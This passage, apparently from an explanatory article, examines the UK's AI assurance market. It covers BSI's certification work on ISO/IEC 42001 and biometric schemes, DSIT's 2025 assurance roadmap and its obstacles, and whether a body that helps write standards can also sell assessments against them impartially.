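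According to the write-up, customers increasingly expect ISO/IEC 42001, particularly in financial services and other heavily regulated fields. It gives no numbers, and the organisations on the panel all had a commercial interest in AI or its assurance. Two days later, McGarr gave a five-minute talk at the British High Commissioner's residence. He is one of three UK speakers mentioned by techUK, which praises the talks but doesn't describe their content. These are his latest dated appearances under his current title, and no change of post has been reported since.

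### The market for assessment

The government wants this market to grow. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published on 3 September, counted 524 companies in the UK market and an estimated 12,500 employees. It put the sector's contribution to the economy at £1.01 billion in 2024 and projected that this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption were reduced. The forecast is very uncertain. In May, the programme for ICAEW's conference had cited the same department's projection of a market of more than £6.53 billion by 2035.

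The department named four obstacles:

- **Quality.** Customers cannot easily tell good assurance from bad, and technical standards are still developing. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report which suggested that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.
- **Skills.** Assurance firms struggle to find people who know enough about machine learning, law, governance and standards, and nobody has settled which combination they need.
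- **Access to information.** Firms hesitate to show outsiders their training data or models, for reasons of confidentiality and security. Some assessments need only documents, while others require full access to a system's inner workings.
- **Innovation.** New capabilities call for new methods of testing, but developers and assurance firms have few places to work on them together.

An auditor can examine the procedures of the tumour software's supplier through documents and interviews, but someone testing the software may need access to the model and the scans. This is one reason it is easier to build a business on certifying organisations than on testing products.

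To raise quality, the department considered certifying or registering individual practitioners, certifying the processes that assurance firms use, and accrediting the firms themselves. It chose to begin with practitioners. Certifying a process such as a bias audit could make services more consistent. The roadmap used BSI's testing service as its example and suggested a future certificate against ISO/IEC 24027, on measuring bias. But certification can be slow and expensive for small firms, and the department feared it might imply a consensus on good practice that does not yet exist. Accrediting firms would help little while there were so few standards to accredit them against. The roadmap did not cover certification of AI products.

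The department also promised £11 million for new assurance methods and a consortium to develop the profession. The consortium started work in June 2026 with BCS as chair, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). In its first year it is due to write a voluntary code of ethics, set out the skills each role requires, and map the information assurance providers need from clients.

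BSI has also expanded its work on assessing AI products. BSI (2026) announced that the Dutch accreditation body had given it temporary accreditation in March 2026 to assess biometric systems under the EU AI Act. The accreditation covers systems that identify people at a distance, infer their emotions or categorise them by physical or behavioural traits. BSI's spokesman for the announcement was Omkar Joshi, who runs AI and digital solutions in Regulatory Services, the division where ICAEW had said McGarr worked.

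In October BSI launched assurance schemes for high-risk biometrics, large language model performance and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). McGarr's job description covers new services of this kind, but that is no evidence that he designed these schemes, and the credit belongs to BSI.

BSI launched the schemes before the international guidance on building them was ready. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) lists a draft framework for developing assessment schemes for AI systems, on which the public could comment until 3 November 2026. Early schemes let customers get an assessment now and give the committee some experience to draw on, but they may need revision once the framework is final.

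### Making standards and selling assessments

A body that helps to make standards and also sells assessments against them could favour standards that create work for auditors, or promote a standard more than it deserves. It might also be lenient with a client who pays for the audit and could go elsewhere. Nobody seems to have published this objection about BSI's AI work, but BSI has raised a similar one about other providers. It noted that AI developers provide many of the assurance services sold in the UK, which raises concerns about independence. Its Global Digital Director also warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers.

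EN 18286, a recent European standard, sets out the quality management system that suppliers of high-risk AI need under the AI Act. SecurityBrief UK reports that BSI led the UK experts who worked on it and that the drafting group included certification bodies. Those bodies may gain business from a standard they helped write, which gives the objection some support.

BSI's main safeguard is the committee system. The working group that wrote ISO/IEC 42001 had 17 British experts and more than 80 from other national bodies, so BSI could not have dictated the text. Certification bodies also have a legitimate place on the committee, because they know which requirements an auditor can check. Other certification bodies can also seek accreditation and compete with BSI for the same audit clients.

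Accreditation is meant to address the worry that assessors will be lenient. McGarr made a similar point in 2025, when he said that UKAS and similar bodies "check that organisations like us are doing the right thing". UKAS is independent of BSI, and it assesses impartiality among other things. ISO/IEC 42006 makes the check more specific to AI, although BSI convened the UK experts who contributed to that standard too.

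This is a good answer about how BSI conducts audits, but a weaker one about the choice of standards. UKAS can find that BSI audits competently and fairly against ISO/IEC 42001. The committees, and the hospitals and regulators who decide how much a certificate should count, have to judge whether the standard is demanding enough for a company that sells tumour-finding software.
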